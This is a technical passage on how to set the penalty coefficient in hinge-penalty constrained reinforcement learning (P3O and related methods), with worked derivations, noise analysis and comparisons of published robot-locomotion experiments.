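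A larger margin helps less if $\eta$ also grows with $\kappa$, as it can in P3O. Zhang and colleagues bound the error from using the old policy's states in place of the new policy's. With one constraint, the loss can be wrong by at most $(1 + \kappa)e$, where $e$ depends on the size of the update and of the advantages. The policy that minimizes this inaccurate loss can be short of the true penalized optimum by twice that amount, because the loss may overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one. Putting $\eta = 2(1+\kappa)e$ into the margin result gives

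$$h \le \frac{2(1+\kappa)e}{\kappa - \lambda^*}.$$

With a multiplier of 1, raising $\kappa$ from 2 to 5 to 20 lowers the bound on the excess from $6e$ to $3e$ to $2.2e$, and no value of $\kappa$ brings it below $2e$. The same increases raise $\eta$, the bound on lost reward, from $6e$ to $12e$ to $42e$. So once $\kappa$ is a few times $\lambda^*$, raising it further barely improves the guarantee on cost and keeps weakening the guarantee on reward. Zhang and colleagues describe the same trade-off without these figures. The bounds are worst-case, and actual errors may be much smaller.

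### The coefficient depends on the units

Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies $\lambda^*$ by ten. In the two-action example, a coefficient of 2 is more than enough when the risky action earns 1, but when that action earns 10, the same coefficient lets the agent take it every time. Multiplying the costs and the limit by ten divides $\lambda^*$ by ten.

How a designer counts violations matters for the same reason. *PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) limits the share of time steps on which a robot exceeds a physical threshold, such as a maximum joint speed. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a violation rate of 0.01 means 10 violations. If the reward is still totaled over the episode, the multiplier for the rate is 1,000 times the multiplier for the count.

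The coefficient needed can also differ widely between tasks in the same benchmark. Milosevic and colleagues report average rewards and costs for several algorithms on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. On Ant, where a four-legged robot should run forward without going too fast, C3PO earned a reward of 3,043 at a cost of 15.0, and a version of PPO with an adaptive multiplier earned 3,210 at a cost of 28.9. That is about 12 more reward per extra unit of cost. On PointGoal, where a simple robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards, a trust-region method earned 19.3 at a cost of 23.3 and C3PO earned 23.8 at a cost of 37.9, or about 0.3 more reward per extra unit. These ratios are crude estimates of the multipliers, since each policy may earn less than the highest reward possible at its cost. But they differ by a factor of about 40, so one coefficient in raw units is unlikely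 to suit both tasks.

### What normalizing the advantages does

Zhang and colleagues deal with this by normalizing the advantages: they subtract the batch mean and divide by the batch standard deviation. Let $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_C$ be the standard deviations of the reward and cost advantages. Dividing the reward surrogate by $\sigma_R$ and the whole hinge by $\sigma_C$ gives a loss proportional to

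$$\mathcal{L}_R + \kappa\,\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_C}\max\{0,\; \mathcal{L}_C\}.$$

The coefficient in the original units is therefore $\kappa\,\sigma_R/\sigma_C$, and the condition for exactness becomes

$$\kappa > \lambda^*\,\frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_R}.$$

If every reward is ten times as large, $\lambda^*$ and $\sigma_R$ both increase tenfold and the normalized threshold stays the same.

Another reason one normalized coefficient can suit many tasks comes from the constrained optimum. There, all actions the policy uses in a given state must be equally good when cost is weighted by $\lambda^*$ and subtracted from reward. Otherwise the policy could improve the Lagrangian by using the better ones more often. For these actions $A_R = \lambda^* A_C$, so $\sigma_R = \lambda^*\sigma_C$. The normalized threshold at the optimum is therefore exactly 1 in any task with one binding constraint, provided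 that the policy can set each action's probability separately, the advantages are exact, and the policy uses actions with different expected costs. By this calculation, P3O's $\kappa = 20$ is twenty times the threshold.

Real training doesn't meet these conditions. If errors in the estimated cost advantages triple $\sigma_C$ and leave $\sigma_R$ unchanged, the normalized threshold is 3. The ratio $\sigma_R/\sigma_C$ also changes from batch to batch, so a coefficient fixed in normalized units varies in the original units.

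### Rescaling the offset

If the code normalizes the advantages but not the hinge's offset, $(1-\gamma)(J_C(\pi_k) - d)$, then the cost surrogate and the offset are on different scales, and the penalty switches on at the wrong cost.

In the earlier example with a limit of 25 and a discounted cost of 20, the penalty should switch on when the surrogate reaches 0.05. If $\sigma_C = 5$ and the code leaves the offset unscaled, the penalty doesn't switch on until the original surrogate reaches 0.25, when the predicted cost is 45. If $\sigma_C = 0.2$, it switches on at a predicted cost of only 21. For a policy that starts above the limit, a large $\sigma_C$ keeps the penalty on too long and a small one switches it off too early.

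Zhang and colleagues print the loss with unnormalized advantages and don't say whether they rescale the offset. A version called N-P3O, for normalized P3O, does rescale it. Ding and colleagues credit this version to *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), by Lee, Schroth and colleagues, which they cite as evidence that normalizing costs can improve performance. *CaT* (2024) also uses N-P3O as a baseline for teaching a four-legged robot to walk. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) applies the normalized method to a two-legged robot and gives the term inside the hinge for each cost as

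$$\mathcal{L}_{C}^{\text{CLIP,N}} + \frac{(1-\gamma)\left(J_{C} - d\right) + \mu_{C}}{\sigma_{C}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{C}^{\text{CLIP,N}}$ is the clipped surrogate computed from normalized cost advantages, and $\mu_C$ is the batch mean of those advantages before normalization.

Dividing by $\sigma_C$ puts the offset on the surrogate's scale. Normalization also subtracts the mean of the estimated cost advantages, which is rarely exactly zero, and this shifts the surrogate by $-\mu_C/\sigma_C$. Adding $\mu_C$ corrects for the shift. Before clipping, the two corrections make the normalized hinge equal to the original hinge divided by $\sigma_C$, so both switch at the same point.

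The mean doesn't need this correction in the reward term, because there it only adds a constant to the loss, which doesn't change the best policy.

### Each update has its own threshold

P3O's practical loss uses states from the old policy, and the KL limit restricts how far the policy can move, so each update is a different problem with its own multiplier.

If the policy is so far below the limit that no permitted change could reach it, that multiplier is zero. It can be much larger than $\lambda^*$ when the policy is above the limit, because lowering the cost uses up part of the permitted change. Suppose one direction of change raises the reward by 1 per unit of distance and a perpendicular direction lowers the cost by 1 per unit, and the update can move a total distance of 1. If the cost must fall by $c$, the reward can still rise by $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. The reward given up per extra unit of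 cost reduction is

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}.$$

The multiplier is 0.75 when the cost must fall by 0.6, 1.33 when it must fall by 0.8, and 7 when it must fall by 0.99. When the cost must fall by exactly 1, only one step meets the limit and no finite multiplier exists.

Missing an update's threshold isn't necessarily serious. With $\kappa = 1$ and a required reduction of 0.8, the penalized update lowers the cost by 0.71 and leaves the rest for the next update. While the cost is above the limit, each step only needs to lower it. With normalized advantages, a small step along the steepest direction (measured by KL divergence) lowers the cost whenever $\kappa$ exceeds the correlation between the reward and cost advantages. A correlation can't exceed 1, so any $\kappa$ above 1 is enough for such a step, again assuming exact advantages and a policy that can change each action's probability separately.

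C3PO's updates can have a positive threshold even when the policy is well below the limit. Milosevic and colleagues let each update use only 5% of the remaining budget in their experiments, so a policy with a remaining budget of 5 can raise its cost by only 0.25 per update. The penalty has to be strong enough to enforce that smaller allowance.

### Published coefficients

Published coefficients range from 1 to 30, but they don't all multiply the same quantity. The lowest comes from *ECO* (2026), which tested P3O and other methods for training a humanoid robot to walk under two constraints, one on energy use.

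| Source and method | Coefficient | What affects its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, P3O | 20 | normalized advantages |
| Milosevic and colleagues, C3PO | 30, with a linear schedule | each update may use 5% of the remaining budget |
| *CSPO*, P3O as a baseline | 20 | OmniSafe code, which does not multiply the excess by $1-\gamma$ |
| *ECO*, P3O as a baseline | 1 for each constraint | the printed loss multiplies the hinge by the probability ratio |

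The agreement on 20 is weak evidence that 20 is a good value, because Milosevic and colleagues ran P3O as a baseline with settings taken from Zhang and colleagues' recommendations. *ECO* reports that P3O with a coefficient of 1 needed little tuning and kept violations low. If *ECO*'s advantages were normalized as in P3O, 1 would be right at the ideal threshold, but its printed loss has a different form, so the two coefficients are not directly comparable.

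Ding and colleagues write that penalty methods, including P3O, need very large or infinite coefficients to be equivalent to the constrained problem. This is true of the plain quadratic penalty but not of the hinge penalty. *CSPO* makes the milder objection that penalty coefficients need careful tuning and often have to be large. Whether a coefficient is large depends on the units. The multipliers of roughly 12 on Ant and roughly 0.3 on PointGoal could both be near 1 after normalization.

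### Ways to choose it

A designer who has a safe policy can start with the safe-policy bound, converted to the units of the loss. If that bound is too loose, the designer can use the results of training to check whether $\kappa$ is large enough. The penalty is zero at every feasible policy, so if the best policy for the penalized objective is feasible, it is also the best feasible policy. This holds for any $\kappa$, and checking feasibility doesn't require knowing $\lambda^*$.

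One could therefore start with a small coefficient and double it whenever training settles above the limit. If the threshold $\lambda^*$ is 5 and the first coefficient is 1, three doublings reach 8. The final coefficient is at most twice the threshold, unless the starting value was already higher. However, training can also settle above the limit because it is stuck in a poor local optimum, in which case further doubling may not help.

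The growth schedule in P3O's pseudocode does not depend on the measured cost, so the designer still has to find a large enough cap, $\kappa_{\max}$. The schedule can be useful because a weak early penalty lets the agent learn the task before the constraint takes full effect. Milosevic and colleagues use their linear schedule for problems where only the final policy has to be feasible.

The other option is to first run an algorithm with an adaptive multiplier and set $\kappa$ to, say, twice the multiplier's final value, which estimates $\lambda^*$ if the run has converged. Adaptive multipliers often oscillate, so averaging over the last part of the run is safer than using the final value alone.

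The two algorithms' coefficients must also be in the same units to be compared. *CSPO* divides the cost surrogate, but not the reward surrogate, by $1-\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ a multiplier of 0.2 in its loss has the same weight as $\kappa = 20$ in P3O. If only one of the two algorithms normalizes its advantages, the conversion must also include the ratio $\sigma_C/\sigma_R$.

An extra training run uses a lot of compute just to find one coefficient, and the adaptive run already produces a policy. The extra run makes more sense when the designer plans many runs on the same task. Because $\lambda^*$ doesn't increase as the limit loosens, an accurate multiplier from the tightest limit is an upper bound on the multipliers for all looser limits. A multiplier from a loose limit may be too small for a tighter one.

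## What happens when the coefficient is too small or too large?

If the penalty coefficient $\kappa$ is below $\lambda^*$, the best policy for the penalized objective exceeds the cost limit. If $\kappa$ is far above $\lambda^*$, the best policy is still the constrained optimum, but training may not reach it, because gradient steps have a finite size and the algorithm can only estimate the cost.

### Below the threshold, the penalty acts as a fixed reward weight

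Let $v(u)$ again be the best reward attainable under a limit of $u$. If $\kappa$ is smaller than the slope of $v$ just above the actual limit $d$, a small violation adds more reward than the penalty subtracts. Some infeasible policy then has a higher penalized reward than every feasible one, so the penalized optimum $\hat{x}$ is infeasible.

If the reward $f$ is concave and the cost $g$ is convex, $\hat{x}$ also maximizes $f(x) - \kappa g(x)$, which has no hinge and no limit. Suppose instead that some point $y$ had a higher value. Because $f - \kappa g$ is concave, a short move from $\hat{x}$ towards $y$ would raise it. If the move were short enough, the cost would still be above $d$, where the penalized objective equals $f - \kappa g$ plus the constant $\kappa d$. The move would therefore raise the penalized objective too, which is impossible because $\hat{x}$ maximizes it.

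When the coefficient is too small, the method has the same goal as training on the reward $R - \kappa C$, the fixed-weight penalty that the hinge was supposed to improve on. In the two-action example with $\kappa = 0.8$, the objective is $p$ up to the limit of 0.4 and $0.2p + 0.32$ beyond it. It keeps rising to 0.52 at $p = 1$, so the agent always takes the risky action.

The violation is smaller when each additional unit of cost adds less reward. Suppose the cost is still $p$ but the reward is $2p - p^2$, so the slope at the limit is $\lambda^* = 1.2$. Above the limit, the penalized objective has slope $2 - 2p - \kappa$, which is zero at $p = 1 - \kappa/2$. With $\kappa = 0.8$, the optimum is $p = 0.6$.

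| $\kappa$ | Cost at the optimum, reward $p$ | Cost at the optimum, reward $2p - p^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With finitely many states and actions, the cost falls in several jumps as $\kappa$ increases. In the earlier example with a third action (reward 0.6, cost 0.2) and a limit of 0.1, $\lambda^* = 3$. Every $\kappa$ below 0.5 gives a cost of 1, and every $\kappa$ between 0.5 and 3 gives a cost of 0.2. Doubling $\kappa$ from 1 to 2 therefore leaves the cost at 0.2, which is still above the limit.

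When the penalty coefficient $\kappa$ is below the threshold, changing the limit $d$ doesn't change the optimal policy's cost, because the limit enters the penalized objective only through the constant $\kappa d$. With reward $2p - p^2$ and $\kappa = 0.8$, the cost is 0.6 whether the limit is 0.5, 0.4 or 0.1.

An experiment with fixed reward weights shows the same pattern. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated drone to circle a track, using only logged data and weights between 0 and 5. With the smallest nonzero weight, the drone's cost was about 83 under a limit of 5, 87 under a limit of 20 and 88 under a limit of 40. The cost may have risen slightly because the weights were a little smaller for looser limits.

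In the same experiment, the cost also jumped sharply from one weight to the next. With a limit of 5, three successive weights gave costs of 16.5 times the limit, 2.5 times the limit and zero, so none came close to the limit itself.

### Signs that the coefficient is too small

If $\kappa$ is too small, the clearest sign in the training curves is a cost that levels off above the limit while the reward is also steady. The hinge term is then active in nearly every update. If $\kappa$ is far too small, the reward is also close to that of unconstrained PPO.

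A cost that is high but still falling is not enough evidence that the coefficient is too small. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, found that P3O was slow to reduce large initial violations on navigation tasks. They attribute this to the linear penalty, whose slope doesn't grow with the violation. In a short run, this slow progress can look like a plateau.

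A plateau above the limit can also mean that training is stuck or that the limit is unattainable. Continuing from the same policy with a larger $\kappa$ is one way to tell these causes apart. If the cost falls, the coefficient was too small. If even a very large $\kappa$ has no effect, training on cost alone from several starting policies shows whether any of them can reach the limit.

Raising $\kappa$ never makes the violation of the best penalized policy larger, even when the problem isn't convex. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be optimal for coefficients $\kappa_1 < \kappa_2$, with excess costs $h_1$ and $h_2$. Each is at least as good as the other at its own coefficient:

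$$\begin{aligned}
f(x_1) - \kappa_1 h_1 &\ge f(x_2) - \kappa_1 h_2,\\
f(x_2) - \kappa_2 h_2 &\ge f(x_1) - \kappa_2 h_1.
\end{aligned}$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\kappa_2 - \kappa_1)(h_1 - h_2) \ge 0$, so $h_2 \le h_1$. Gao and colleagues prove a similar result for their penalty. So if a larger coefficient leads to a larger violation in practice, the cause is in the training, such as unstable steps or a different local optimum.

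### What P3O's error bound implies

Zhang and colleagues warn against a very large $\kappa$ because of their second theorem, which bounds the error from using $d^{\pi_k}$ in place of $d^{\pi}$.

The first step bounds the error in one surrogate, for reward or cost. Let $\bar{A}(s)$ be the average advantage of the new policy's actions in state $s$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest absolute value of $\bar{A}(s)$ over all states. The exact and approximate surrogates average the same $\bar{A}(s)$ over different states, so their difference is

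$$\left|\sum_s \left(d^{\pi}(s) - d^{\pi_k}(s)\right)\bar{A}(s)\right| \le \varepsilon \sum_s \left|d^{\pi}(s) - d^{\pi_k}(s)\right|.$$

The second step, which Zhang and colleagues take from Achiam and colleagues, bounds how far the states can shift. Let $D_{TV}(s)$ be half the total difference between the two policies' action probabilities in state $s$, and let $\delta$ be their average KL divergence. Then

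$$\sum_s \left|d^{\pi}(s) - d^{\pi_k}(s)\right| \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_k}}\left[D_{TV}(s)\right] \le \frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first inequality holds because different action probabilities shift the distribution of next states by at most $2D_{TV}(s)$, and the discounted effects of these shifts add up over later steps. The second uses Pinsker's inequality, which says that $D_{TV}$ is at most the square root of half the KL divergence.

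The third step adds the hinges. For any numbers $a$ and $b$, $\max(0, a)$ and $\max(0, b)$ differ by no more than $a$ and $b$ do. Each hinge's error is therefore at most the error of the cost surrogate inside it. With $m$ constraints, and $\varepsilon$ now the largest value for the reward or any cost, the total error is at most

$$(1 + \kappa m)\,\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma}.$$

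For a fixed update size, the worst-case error grows linearly with $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ were four times as large and $\varepsilon$ didn't change, the KL divergence would have to be about 16 times smaller to keep the bound the same.

The actual error does not always grow with $\kappa$. In the earlier example of the agent that enters a room and presses a button, the cost surrogate is exact, so a larger $\kappa$ adds no error.

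The bound is also too loose to be informative at P3O's listed settings. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a KL limit of $\delta = 0.01$, it limits the error in one surrogate to $14\varepsilon$. But the absolute differences between two distributions sum to at most 2, which by itself limits the error to $2\varepsilon$. The theorem gives a tighter bound only when $\delta$ is below about 0.0002, a fiftieth of the listed value.

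The theorem doesn't imply that too large a $\kappa$ reduces performance, as Zhang and colleagues conclude it does. It gives an upper bound on the error of a loss, and it doesn't cover clipping or sampling noise. There are better reasons to expect problems from a large coefficient.

### The cost gradient outweighs the reward gradient

While the penalty is on, the policy moves along the reward gradient minus $\kappa$ times the cost gradient. Suppose the two gradients are perpendicular and have the same length, as they roughly do with normalized advantages. A step then makes only $1/\sqrt{1+\kappa^2}$ of the reward progress of an equally long step along the reward gradient, which is 45% at $\kappa = 2$ and 5% at $\kappa = 20$. So with a large $\kappa$, an agent that starts far above the limit learns little about its task until its cost has fallen.

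A large penalty coefficient can slow learning even after the penalty switches off. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the Adam optimizer, which divides each step by a running root-mean-square of past gradients. If 5% of the gradients are 20 times as large as the rest, the root-mean-square is about 4.6 times the ordinary gradient size, so steps that only improve reward become about 4.6 times smaller. Adam shrinks the large penalty steps by the same factor, which makes the jumps smaller but slows learning between them.

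Near the limit, a large coefficient makes the steps taken above the limit larger than those taken below it. In the two-action example, a plain gradient step on $p$ with a step size of 0.01 raises $p$ by 0.01 below the limit and lowers it by $0.01(\kappa - 1)$ above the limit.

With $\kappa = 2$, $p$ alternates between, say, 0.405 and 0.395, and averages 0.40. With $\kappa = 20$, one step takes $p$ from 0.405 to 0.215, and $p$ then takes 19 steps to return. The average is 0.31, so the agent loses over a fifth of the attainable reward. Training could end at any point in this cycle. A step size of 0.001 raises the average to 0.391, so reducing the learning rate late in training recovers most of the lost reward.

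This cycle occurs because the hinge has a corner at the limit, the only point where the penalty can exactly offset the reward's slope. Just off the corner, a gradient step uses a multiplier of either 0 or $\kappa$, so training can only produce $\lambda^*$ as an average over many steps. In the cycle with $\kappa = 20$, the penalty is on in one step out of 20, so the average multiplier is $20/20 = 1 = \lambda^*$.

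The gradient of the ReLU is undefined only when the cost equals the limit exactly. It is well defined on either side, and the difficulty is the size of the jump between the two sides. Gao and colleagues instead argue that the ReLU removes gradient information around the boundary, which makes the best policy harder to find.

How far a penalty step overshoots also depends on how quickly cost changes with the network's weights. With step size $\eta$, the penalty's part of a small gradient step changes the cost by about

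$$-\eta\kappa\,\|\nabla g\|^2.$$

If $\eta\kappa = 0.01$, the penalty's gradient step lowers the cost by 1 where the gradient norm is 10 and by 9 where it is 30. If the policy exceeds the cost limit by 3, the same coefficient therefore corrects too little in the first case and overshoots in the second. *CSPO* identifies steep boundaries as a cause of overshooting and oscillation for this reason, and scales its correction to account for them.

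### Noisy cost estimates leave part of the budget unused

The estimated cost can exceed the limit even when the true cost is below it, and a large coefficient makes this error more harmful. A short calculation can estimate the size of the effect, though it is a rough model of training and not a published result for P3O.

Suppose the estimated cost equals the true cost $J_C$ plus Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose also that the hinge stays either on or off for a whole update, that updates are small, and that the noise that switches the hinge is uncorrelated with the noise in the gradients. If the hinge is on with probability $q$, the average multiplier is $\kappa q$. Training settles where this equals the price of cost. If that price is close to $\lambda^*$ near the limit, then

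$$\kappa\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{J_C - d}{\sigma}\right) = \lambda^*, \qquad \text{so} \qquad J_C = d + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\lambda^*}{\kappa}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. With $\kappa = 20$ and $\lambda^* = 1$, the hinge is on in 5% of updates and the mean cost is about $1.6\sigma$ below the limit.

| $\kappa/\lambda^*$ | Share of updates with the hinge on | Mean cost |
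|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 80% | $0.8\sigma$ above the limit |
| 2 | 50% | at the limit |
| 5 | 20% | $0.8\sigma$ below |
| 20 | 5% | $1.6\sigma$ below |
| 100 | 1% | $2.3\sigma$ below |

Under these assumptions the penalty is no longer exact. A coefficient slightly above $\lambda^*$ leaves the policy's mean cost above the limit, and only $\kappa = 2\lambda^*$ brings it to the limit. This happens because averaging over the noise rounds off the hinge's corner, so the expected penalty starts to rise before the mean cost reaches the limit.

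In the earlier example of noisy episode costs, $\sigma$ is about 5.5 with 30 episodes per update. With a cost limit of 25, a coefficient of $20\lambda^*$ gives a mean cost of about 16, and $5\lambda^*$ gives about 20. If each update uses 300 episodes instead, $20\lambda^*$ gives about 22. The lost reward is roughly $\lambda^*$ times the unused budget.

The two-action example behaves the same way. With batches of 100 decisions, the agent settles at about $p = 0.32$ when $\kappa = 20$ and about $p = 0.36$ when $\kappa = 5$.

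P3O computes the hinge and the gradients from the same batch, so the assumption that they are uncorrelated is only approximately true. Wolf and colleagues point out that this biases the penalty gradient in their method, which uses a squared hinge. In the two-action example at $p = 0.4$, a batch of 100 with exact advantages gives an estimated cost gradient of 1 if it contains 40 risky actions and 1.08 if it contains 50. Batches that switch the penalty on therefore tend to overestimate the cost gradient, which pushes the policy slightly further below the limit.

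The assumption that the hinge doesn't switch during an update matters more. It usually holds in OmniSafe's implementation, but with the formula in the P3O paper, a large enough update can stop where the predicted cost reaches the limit. If the batch overestimates the cost by 3, the new policy then ends up 3 below the limit, and an underestimate of 3 puts it 3 above. These errors average out, so there is no systematic loss of budget.

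Zhang and colleagues' results fit this second case better on at least one task. In PointGather, an agent collects apples and should average at most 0.5 bombs per episode. Each update uses 30 episodes. If bomb counts follow a Poisson distribution and $\kappa/\lambda^* = 20$, the first calculation predicts an average of about 0.33. P3O's reported cost was 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.10. A multiplier much larger than 1 in normalized units could also explain this result. On AntCircle, where the limit is 50, the reported cost was 46.2.

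Petsagkourakis and colleagues warn that a large coefficient makes policies overly conservative and a small one makes them ignore the constraints. They apply a quadratic penalty to violations in each simulated run, so random disturbances incur a penalty even when the average run is within the limit. Increasing the coefficient therefore pushes the average further inside the limit.

When the coefficient is too large, training curves typically show either a cost well below the limit or a sawtooth pattern, in which cost and reward drop suddenly and then recover slowly. Once training has settled, $\kappa$ times the share of steps with the hinge on estimates $\lambda^*$, so that share is worth recording. If the hinge is on in 10% of steps at $\kappa = 20$, the multiplier is about 2, and a coefficient of 4 to 6 would probably be enough.

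### Experiments that vary the coefficient

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues tested different values of $\kappa$ with normalized advantages and reported stable results over a wide range. This is compatible with the noise calculation, in which raising $\kappa$ from $10\lambda^*$ to $40\lambda^*$ only moves the mean cost from $1.3\sigma$ to $2.0\sigma$ below the limit. They also changed the cost limit on AntCircle and found that P3O's cost followed it each time, which wouldn't happen if the coefficient were below the threshold.

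Training can be more sensitive to the coefficient when the penalty is part of the reward. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) tested different coefficients, using a single random seed, for a penalty on missing a target at the end of an episode. A coefficient of 100 was too small for the policy to learn to reach the target, while 1,000 made the gradients so variable that training became unstable.

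Wolf and colleagues provide more detailed measurements for a squared hinge. In their grid world, the exploring agent has to avoid four holes. Once the coefficient was large enough to enforce the constraint, raising it by several orders of magnitude hardly changed the agent's final performance. Larger coefficients mainly slowed training, which took about 2,200 epochs with a coefficient of 0.005, 5,000 with 1 and 10,000 with 100. On a cart-pole task, coefficients from 10 to 200 gave similar final results, with differences well within the variation between seeds.

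They also lowered the cost of a hole from 50 to 2 and found that they needed larger coefficients for similar results. They tested coefficients about 25 times the original ones, which matches the 25-fold reduction in cost. With a plain hinge, multiplying the coefficient by 25 exactly offsets this reduction. A squared hinge also squares the cost, so keeping the same penalty for the same number of hole visits would take a coefficient 625 times as large (ignoring a tiny negative cost on safe tiles).

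The closest test of a hinge coefficient comes from Chemingui and colleagues, although their algorithm adjusts a multiplier and has no explicit hinge. It chooses the multiplier from a few values between 0 and a cap $C$, always looking for the one that makes the Lagrangian smallest. For any fixed policy,

$$\min_{0 \le \lambda \le C}\left[J_R - \lambda(J_C - d)\right] = J_R - C\max(0,\; J_C - d),$$

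because the minimum is at $\lambda = C$ when the policy is over the limit and at $\lambda = 0$ when it is under. The cap therefore plays the role of $\kappa$.

One experiment tested caps of 2, 5 and 10 on eight simulated robot tasks, with a cost limit of 5 and three seeds. With a cap of 2, the average cost exceeded the limit on five tasks. With caps of 5 and 10, it stayed within the limit on all eight. The table shows results for four of the tasks, with cost as a multiple of the limit and reward on the benchmark's normalized scale.

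| Task | Cap 2: reward, cost | Cap 5: reward, cost | Cap 10: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroneCircle | 0.79, 13.32 | 0.49, 0.23 | 0.37, 0.00 |
| CarCircle | 0.75, 8.07 | 0.66, 0.11 | 0.57, 0.00 |
| AntCircle | 0.58, 0.25 | 0.48, 0.00 | 0.41, 0.04 |
| CarRun | 0.97, 0.06 | 0.96, 0.02 | 0.95, 0.00 |

The violations with a cap of 2 conflict with part of the paper's theory. Chemingui and colleagues argue that if the optimal multiplier is positive, replacing it with 1 still gives a solution, so bounding the multiplier does no harm. But the constrained optimum must also maximize the Lagrangian at the new multiplier, so the cap has to be at least $\lambda^*$. If the risky action in the two-action example earned 2, $\lambda^*$ would be 2. At $\lambda = 1$, always taking the risky action would then give a Lagrangian of $2 - 0.6 = 1.4$, while the correct policy would give only 0.8.

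The exactness theorem also predicts that raising a cap that is already large enough should leave the reward unchanged. But when the cap rose from 5 to 10, the reward fell on six of the eight tasks, by about a quarter on DroneCircle and almost 40% on AntRun. On all six, the cost was already less than a quarter of the limit at a cap of 5, so the extra caution was unnecessary. The reward probably fell because the algorithm keeps switching between a few fixed multipliers, including the cap. A higher cap makes those switches larger, much as a larger $\kappa$ makes the steps down from the limit larger in the two-action example.

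## Can a different penalty shape make the coefficient matter less?

A smoother penalty can make training less sensitive to $\kappa$, but it moves the best penalized policy away from the constrained optimum. Five methods published between 2024 and 2026 change either the shape of the hinge or its position. Of these, only C3PO, which moves the hinge, is exact in the form tested.

### What slope the penalty needs at the limit

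Let $x = J_C - d$ be the excess cost, which is negative below the limit, and let the penalty be $\kappa\,\varphi(x)$ for some convex function $\varphi$. In the two-action example, the objective is $p - \kappa\,\varphi(p - 0.4)$. Raising $p$ slightly above 0.4 adds 1 to the reward per unit of $p$ and $\kappa\,\varphi'(0^+)$ to the penalty, where $\varphi'(0^+)$ is the slope just above the limit. Lowering $p$ gives up 1 per unit and saves $\kappa\,\varphi'(0^-)$, with the slope taken just below the limit. The correct policy, $p = 0.4$, is optimal if and only if neither move improves the objective:

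$$\kappa\,\varphi'(0^-) \;\le\; \lambda^* \;\le\; \kappa\,\varphi'(0^+).$$

The hinge has a slope of 0 below the limit and $\kappa$ above it, so any $\kappa$ of at least $\lambda^*$ works. A leaky ReLU keeps a small slope below the limit, so it works only for a range of $\kappa$. If that small slope is a tenth of the slope above the limit, $\kappa$ must lie between $\lambda^*$ and $10\lambda^*$. In the two-action example, the agent never takes the risky action when $\kappa$ is above $10\lambda^*$.

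A penalty that is smooth at the limit has the same slope on both sides. If that slope is $\kappa$, the two inequalities reduce to $\kappa = \lambda^*$, so the limit is optimal for exactly one value of the coefficient, which the designer doesn't know.

### Penalties that act below the limit

Hazra and colleagues wanted an incentive to stay below the limit, which the hinge doesn't provide. Their algorithm, Incrementally Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (IP3O), starts from the exponential linear unit (ELU), which equals $x$ above zero and $\alpha(e^x - 1)$ below. Its slope jumps from $\alpha$ to 1 at the limit, so for $\alpha$ below 1 the penalty would be exact for any $\kappa$ between $\lambda^*$ and $\lambda^*/\alpha$.

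Hazra and colleagues treat the jump as a defect. Their final loss uses a continuously differentiable version, CELU:

$$\text{CELU}(x) = \begin{cases} x & x \ge 0,\\ \alpha\left(e^{x/\alpha} - 1\right) & x < 0. \end{cases}$$

The penalty's slope is now $\kappa$ on both sides of the limit and $\kappa e^{x/\alpha}$ below it. For $\kappa > \lambda^*$, this slope equals $\lambda^*$ at

$$x = -\alpha \ln\frac{\kappa}{\lambda^*},$$

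so the optimum lies below the limit. With $\alpha = 0.1$ in the two-action example, $\kappa = 2$ gives $p = 0.33$ and $\kappa = 20$ gives $p = 0.10$.

This contradicts Hazra and colleagues' first theorem, which claims exactness for every $\kappa \ge \lambda^*$. The proof needs $\kappa\,\text{CELU}(x) \ge \lambda^* x$ below the limit, which they justify by noting that CELU never falls below $-\alpha$. But the inequality fails just under the limit. With $\kappa = 2$, $\lambda^* = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $x = -0.05$, the left side is $-0.079$ and the right side is $-0.05$. In the proof of their second theorem, they acknowledge that the penalty keeps moving the policy after it has met the limit, and that this restricts the reward.

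The gap can be noticeable at their settings. They use a coefficient of 20, which at $\gamma = 0.99$ has the same weight as $\kappa = 2{,}000$ in P3O because of how their loss scales the cost. If $\lambda^*$ is 1, the optimum is then $7.6\alpha$ below the limit. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for running tasks, 0.1 for Safety Gymnasium's navigation tasks and 1 for a third set of tasks, which gives gaps of 3.8, 0.8 and 7.6, with a limit of 25.

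Hazra and colleagues tested several values of $\alpha$ on two running tasks. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the policy earned more reward than with 0.5 but often violated the cost limit, as one would expect if a smaller gap leaves less room for noise. Values above 0.5 didn't improve constraint satisfaction much. They also varied the cost limit, but they didn't vary $\kappa$ or test a plain hinge in the same code, so their experiments don't show how much of IP3O's performance comes from the penalty's shape.

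### What smoothing gains

The formula for IP3O's optimum also shows why one might accept the bias. The coefficient $\kappa$ enters only through a logarithm, so multiplying it by ten moves the optimum by $2.3\alpha$. The penalty's curvature at the optimum is $\lambda^*/\alpha$ for any $\kappa$, so increasing $\kappa$ doesn't make gradient steps near the optimum less stable.

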